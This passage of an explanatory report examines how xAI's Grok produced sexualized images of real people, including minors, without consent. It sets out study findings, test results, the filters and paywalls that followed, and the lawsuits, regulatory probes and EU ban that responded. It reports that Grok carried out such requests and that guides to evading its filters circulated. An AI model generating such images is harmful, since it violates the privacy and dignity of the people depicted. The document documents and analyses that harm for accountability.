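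About 86 percent of the conversations targeted one person, and about 81 percent of the people targeted appeared to be women. The model classed 25 percent of the targets as content creators, 24 percent as celebrities, 23 percent as private individuals and 5 percent as politicians. The role breakdown is unreliable because the model's role labels matched human judgment only 52 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for names. The two people the model named most often, an American singer and an American actress, each appeared in 28 conversations. Donald Trump appeared in 20, and Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

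A small group of users was responsible for much of the abuse. The confirmed conversations came from 839 users, about 4 percent of everyone who had asked Grok for an image. Of these, 170 appeared at least twice and accounted for 56 percent of the conversations. The nine most active accounted for 20 percent. X could have removed a fifth of the cases in the sample by suspending nine accounts, if their owners didn't come back under new names. The 669 users who appeared only once would have been much harder to stop that way.

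The study covers only public conversations and cannot show what people made privately or what happened to a picture after Grok posted it. Whether an image counted as intimate depended on the judgment of the one researcher who checked it. The abuse continued throughout the five weeks, usually making up a few percent of each day's image conversations and slightly over 6 percent on one day.

### Why 3 percent and 65 percent are not comparable

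The Delft team's figure of 3 percent cannot be compared with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's earlier finding that 65 percent of Grok's images were sexualized around New Year. The two studies measured different things, so the lower figure does not show that the problem shrank.

The center counted realistic sexualized images of fictional people, such as an invented woman in a bikini. The Delft researchers counted a conversation only if a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had made one. These definitions can produce very different results. If 650 of 1,000 images showed people in a sexualized way and 620 of those people were fictional, the center's method would give 65 percent and the Delft method about 3 percent. The share of fictional people in the January images was probably smaller than in this example, because most requests to Grok came in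 replies to other people's posts.

Because the definitions differ, the Delft study could also count edits that the center might not have considered revealing enough, such as opening two buttons on a real woman's shirt.

The studies also covered different people. The center's sample came mostly from the peak of the trend, when anyone could tag Grok to get a free image. By February, only subscribers could. The center counted individual images, while the Delft team counted conversations, which can contain several images. The center did not try to establish consent, but the Delft team at least separated people who wrote about themselves from people who wrote about others.

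Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the abuse had increased or decreased, because they have no sample from before the restrictions. The best public evidence of improvement is from AI Forensics, which used the same category in both its samples and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen sharply by 13 and 14 January. But its second sample covers only those two days and mostly predates the announcement of 14 January, so it provides little evidence of what the announcement achieved. Researchers could get the missing earlier sample by applying the Delft method to conversations from early January, if anyone kept both the requests and the pictures.

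### WIRED's report of 11 June

The tests after March covered Grok's website. In April, after NBC reported on similar material, X's safety team said it prohibited people from using its tools "to undress real people". On 11 June WIRED reported finding dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of real women, apparently made without their consent, among hundreds of public links to Grok's website. Some were obviously artificial, but others looked like photographs or film. The women included celebrities and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the DEFIANCE Act's lead sponsor in the House, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

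The material disappeared from the website after WIRED asked about it. Grok's website does not show when something was made, so some of the images may have been older than xAI's latest filters, although links to some had appeared on X only days before. People had chosen to share these images, as they had the links WIRED collected in January, so the images do not show what users typically made in private.

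WIRED also tried the problematic prompts on other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them. Gemini rejected one prompt but made an image of a celebrity for another. Henry Ajder, a researcher who has tracked deepfakes for almost a decade, said xAI had still not brought Grok "up to the standard of the other mainstream tools".

Researchers told WIRED that the filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users complained about the stricter moderation on Reddit and on deepfake forums, which is fairly good evidence that it was having some effect. At the same time, the French technology site Clubic noted in *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

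No comparable outside test conducted since June is publicly known. X and xAI have promised the Canadian commissioner a yearly outside audit and quarterly reports with statistics.

### Paid access, regional blocks and request filters

The subscriber limit probably reduced the number of images substantially. Before the limit, verified users made 22 percent of the Grok images in AI Forensics' sample, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. If subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, the total would have fallen by 78 percent. Genevieve Oh's hourly count of sexualized images fell by about 80 percent over the same days.

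A filter is more likely than the charge to have reduced the *share* of images that showed people in minimal attire, because charging money would probably have lowered that share only if subscribers had much tamer tastes than other users. xAI says it introduced both measures on the same day, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects precisely.

Requiring payment did not stop determined users. The 839 users in the Delft study were presumably subscribers, since Grok's account no longer made images for anyone else. Like Lefkowitz, AI Forensics objected that X had turned the restriction into a source of income. The requirement still has some merit, because a company can identify and exclude a subscriber more easily than someone with a free, anonymous account. X told the commissioner that it suspended repeat offenders, yet repeat users accounted for a substantial share of the Delft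 cases throughout the five weeks.

There was no sign in the tests that the regional block worked. CBS News got the same result from its British device as it did when it appeared to be in Belgium or the United States, and the Reuters reporter in London also obtained bikini pictures. Britain was an obvious place for X to apply the block, because its law on sharing intimate deepfakes covers people in their underwear. X may have applied the block only to the public account, which would explain these results but would not make the block much more useful. Even a block that worked perfectly would depend on where the user is, so somebody in Texas could still alter a photograph of a woman in Manchester.

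Filters achieved more, at least on the public account, but they seem to have worked best against the requests that had already caused a scandal. xAI told the commissioner that before the controversy it already had filters for both requests and finished pictures, including some that looked for words such as "child", but Grok still posted sexualized pictures of children. After January, Grok's public account mostly refused requests for bikinis but still carried out many other edits that sexualized real people. In June, five months after X announced its block, xAI was still developing and testing a system that would take the context of a request into account.

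## What courts and regulators have done about Grok

As of early December 2026, only Canada's privacy commissioner is publicly known to have formally found that Grok's sexualized images broke the law. British and European Union authorities have opened investigations but not reached decisions, and no court is publicly known to have held xAI liable.

The cases rest on different legal duties, so they can cover different pictures. A claim that Grok was an unsafe product, or that xAI misused someone's photograph, doesn't depend heavily on how much skin the picture showed, whereas a claim under intimate-image laws does.

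### Product safety and privacy claims

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January, two days after the Senate vote. The women filed their proposed class action in California later that month.

Some plaintiffs are suing over the pictures as injuries caused by badly designed software. In a typical design claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost. She doesn't have to identify the anonymous user who requested the picture, whereas many suits under the DEFIANCE Act could fail because the plaintiff can't identify that user.

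Vergnolle cites an amended complaint alleging that xAI failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails". The plaintiffs would have to show that the industry had such a standard. It helps their case that Grok's rivals refused in the January Reuters test, though xAI could reply that Gemini later complied with one of WIRED's prompts.

US federal evidence rules normally bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements, such as the filters xAI added in January, to prove that the earlier product was defective. Plaintiffs can use such improvements to show that a safer design was possible, but only if the company disputes that.

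The judge's known rulings in the class action, most recently the refusal in September to pause or move it, are procedural.

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California on 16 March. They allege that a Grok user turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse material without their knowledge, and they want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from making such images. No decision on the order is publicly known.

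In September, another proposed class action accused xAI of training Grok on CSAM. Grok's output alone can't prove this, because a model can combine things it learned separately. The plaintiffs would need records of the training data, or testimony from people who handled it.

Baltimore sued xAI on 25 March, alleging that the company violated consumer-protection law. Such law usually concerns whether a business deceived people or treated them unfairly, so the city may not have to prove that any particular picture was an intimate image.

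In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI on 3 June for misuse of private information, alleging that people had used Grok to make fake sexualized images of her. An English court would ask whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy and then weigh that against freedom of expression. xAI might argue that a picture of an invented body reveals nothing about her. But in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), a Court of Appeal judge said the question was whether information was private, not whether it was true.

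In June, Clubic reported that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had estimated its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in the documents for its stock-market listing. Companies must warn investors about possible losses, so the figure is not an admission of liability.

### State and federal enforcement in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced on 14 January that he was investigating whether xAI had broken state law. He cited an "avalanche of reports" about sexual material that the company had "produced and posted online", describing xAI as the maker of the images. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop letting people generate sexual deepfakes. Their letter was not legally binding, but each of them could bring a case under their own state's laws. No findings from the California investigation are publicly known.

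Members of Congress asked in January for enforcement of the Take It Down Act, but no federal case against X or xAI under that law is publicly known. Timing may be part of the reason, since the Federal Trade Commission could not enforce the duty to remove images until 19 May, long after the worst of the episode. However, the duty does not appear to be limited to new images. If a forgery from January was still on X in June, the woman shown could have sent a valid report, and X would have had 48 hours to remove the image. A platform that ignores such reports risks civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

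The act's criminal provisions were already in force in January but would be difficult to use against xAI. The lack of a case could therefore be due as much to the weakness of the available charges as to any reluctance to confront Musk.

There is little evidence on whether people make fewer sexual deepfakes because of the law. According to a one-sentence summary by Fontana and colleagues, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums where people make them and found that a new US regulation did not suppress the activity. Fontana and colleagues don't name the regulation, but the Take It Down Act is the most likely candidate.

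This result is discouraging for anyone who hoped the law would deter committed users, but it is weaker evidence about X. People who join a forum to make deepfakes are probably harder to deter than people who copy a trend under a stranger's photograph, and a forum's operators may be outside the United States. Since the act does not prohibit making a forgery, it could help victims get pictures removed from large platforms without changing what happens on the forums.

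### X's duty to assess risks under EU law

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to look for serious risks in their own services and reduce them (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had met these duties when it added Grok's features.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also describes X's more specific duty to assess Grok features that would have a "critical impact" on the platform's risks, and to send the Commission a report, before deploying them. If the edit button was such a feature, X should have considered how people might abuse it before releasing it.

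The European Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is a reason to investigate, but it stressed that opening the case did not predetermine its outcome, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports from X that were available by December 2026 and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk or assessed it. The Commission has not made such a finding.

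Vergnolle examined how the companies and their software fit together and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a system related to it. X might argue in response that Grok is xAI's product and so did not belong in X's reports. Vergnolle's conclusion seems clearly right for Grok's public account, which posts on X and takes its photographs from there, but is more debatable for Grok's own website, which people can use without X.

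The reports also covered child protection narrowly, dealing mostly with age checks and controls on minors' access to the platform. These measures do not protect a child whose photograph an adult gives to Grok. One report described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread on X as a "low risk item".

The investigation was still pending on 3 December, when the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta under the same risk duties, in a case about scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had left a known risk largely unchanged through four annual reports. The Commission had opened that case in April 2024, so the preliminary findings took about 31 months. At the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in the second half of 2028, and a final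 decision later. One case is a poor basis for a forecast, but the Commission's process is clearly slow.

The European Commission has fined X €120 million for breaking the EU's digital transparency rules, a matter separate from Grok. The US government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

### Ofcom's investigation in Britain

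Britain's Online Safety Act imposes similar duties. It has required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content since March 2025, nine months before X released the edit button.

In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot's images mainly when users can share them with other users of the service, or when the chatbot searches the internet to produce them. Ofcom therefore could not investigate Grok's own website and app for creating illegal images, even though they produced the most explicit material. It could examine only whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography, and was considering a separate investigation of that.

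Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information. It also planned to run its own tests of X and Grok in February and March, with researchers using Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Such tests give a regulator evidence that does not depend on the company's disclosures.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, states that the regulator will now focus on X's duties on illegal content, including its risk assessment. Ofcom has set aside the duties to protect children from harmful but legal material and has made no findings on them. It had discovered that some accounts without verified ages could open pornography on X under certain conditions, which X fixed after Ofcom raised it.

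The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described Ofcom as "disclosing new restrictions on the Grok AI chatbot", but Ofcom itself described changes to X's age checks and said the problem they addressed was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The article also mentions the results of Reuters tests, which are not Ofcom's findings.

X also promised Ofcom in May that it would deal faster with reports of hate and terrorist content. Those commitments are separate from the Grok case, according to *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026).

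If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It hadn't announced one by 14 October, nine months after it opened the case, but it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. It was also preparing to enforce wider rules. Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

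### Data protection law

Privacy regulators start with the original photograph rather than the edited image. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a lawful reason to process it. Regulators can therefore challenge a bikini edit even when it falls outside the laws on nudity.

On 11 June the Canadian commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated the country's federal privacy law. The finding has more weight than the accusations in a complaint because X and xAI gave their own account during the investigation. The commissioner cannot impose fines under that law, so the practical results are the companies' promises of outside audits and regular statistics, whose value depends on what the audits show.

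Canadian members of parliament also tried to extend criminal law to bikini pictures. In the spring they amended a bill on sexual deepfakes to include "nearly nude" images, but rejected a broader proposal to include sexualized or humiliating pictures, such as those showing people in transparent swimwear or covered in bruises.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the EU's lead data protection regulator for X because the company has its European base there. In February, it opened an inquiry under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists the four articles involved. Articles 5 and 6 concern whether personal data was processed fairly and lawfully. Article 25 requires a company to build data protection into a product, and Article 35 requires it to assess the likely effects of risky processing before starting it.

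These last two articles could have made X consider requests to undress people before it launched the feature. Yet the maximum fine for failing to take the preventive steps they require is generally 2 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, compared with 4 percent for processing data unlawfully.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how the companies developed and deployed Grok, so it may examine the standalone service, which Ofcom could not. Neither the Irish nor the British privacy regulator is known to have announced findings.

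### Criminal investigations and national blocks

French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Prosecutors first investigated suspected manipulation of X's algorithms and fraudulent data extraction, and later expanded the investigation to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. They summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors told the BBC they could continue without him.

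Le Monde reported in March, in an article Vergnolle cites, that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That would be a much more serious accusation than negligence, because it would mean he wanted the attention the images brought. No court is publicly known to have ruled on the suspicion.

Irish police had 244 investigations connected with Grok by 3 March, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material. Britain's new offence of creating or requesting an intimate image without consent took effect on 6 February. Kendall had promised more than three weeks earlier that it would take effect within days. People who requested images in January could not be prosecuted under the new offence, though they could still be prosecuted for sharing them.

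The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, citing its laws on child pornography and cybercrime. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked it.

| Country | Block began | Block ended | Why the government restored access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | Promises from the company |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | X announced further safety measures |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | xAI promised to remove certain tools over child-safety concerns |

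The blocks gave the three governments some leverage, since the company offered each of them something in return for restoring access. But Grok still carried out most of the prompts in the second round of Reuters tests, after Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks. The reporters were in Britain and the United States, and the company may have set stricter limits in Asia. Nobody has published a comparable test from the three countries, so it isn't known whether their governments got what they asked for.

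Japan had less leverage because its AI law contains no penalties for refusing to cooperate. Officials summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and gave them written questions, but a week later the company had not replied.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

Most official action so far came after Grok was released, but the EU is now trying to keep similar products off the market. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make nonconsensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

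The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to revise the act did not include the ban. The EU's member states added a version in March 2026, and the European Parliament put forward its own, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May. The timing is consistent with a reaction to Grok, though nudification tools had been a known problem for years.

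The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes two prohibitions on companies that supply AI systems. They may not sell a system whose purpose is to create the banned content, such as a typical nudification app, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent people from creating it. The second prohibition matters more for Grok, a general-purpose product that people can misuse. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

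A third prohibition covers "deployers" who use a system to create the banned content. It would not apply to most X users, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes. The EU ban is therefore nearly the opposite of the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue users but probably do little about companies.

However, the two laws cover broadly similar pictures. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the EU ban applies to realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without explicit consent, and companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. The ban would probably not cover an edit that puts a woman in an opaque bikini. Cuatrecasas adds that altering an existing picture does not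 count as manipulation if the result exposes no more of the intimate parts than the original did.

Details may change, because the Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The article is AI-written and links to the consultation.

*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban began. One day is too short a time to judge the law, but it will be hard to enforce against websites run from outside the EU. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reported that on the first day the Commission demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps from spreading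 on their platforms. Pressure on those companies could cut off many customers even if the operators ignore the Commission.

Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed another law when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. That objection is fair for Grok's public account. But the Act's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, according to Shultz, Heumann and colleagues in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026). They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or otherwise associated with them, for example by a page that linked a member's biography to a nudification app. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online.

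### Prevention and remedies

The EU's Digital Services Act and GDPR both require companies to assess risks in advance, so Shultz and colleagues went too far when they argued in October that EU rules apply only after the harm is done. They were correct that the rules set no fixed deadline for removing pictures, unlike the 48 hours in the United States and Britain. The table compares what the main laws can require before and after someone makes an image.

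| Law or action | Before anyone makes an image | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Product and privacy lawsuits | No direct duty, though the fear of damages may encourage safeguards | Damages for victims and orders to change the product |
| Take It Down Act | A working system for reports | Removal within 48 hours, penalties and prosecution of publishers |
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessment, safeguards and, for critical features, a report before release | Fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue |
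| Online Safety Act | Risk assessment and proportionate safeguards | Fines and, in serious cases, court orders blocking the site |
| GDPR | Data protection by design and an impact assessment | Fines and orders to stop unlawful processing |
| National blocks | No access until the company makes changes | No compensation or removal of existing copies |
| EU nudification ban | No sale without reasonable safeguards | Fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide revenue |

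X released the edit button even though preventive duties under the Digital Services Act, the Online Safety Act and the GDPR were already in force. All three laws depend largely on the company assessing itself honestly, and none of them generally requires a regulator to approve a feature before release. The EU ban's requirement for safeguards is more concrete than a duty to assess risk, but it has a similar weakness, because an authority may not learn that a safeguard doesn't work until people complain about the pictures.

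Private lawsuits come too late to prevent the first picture, but they can compensate the person in it. Fines from the Commission or Ofcom would go to public funds, so even if Ofcom fined X the maximum amount, Jess Asato would still have to win her own case to receive any money.
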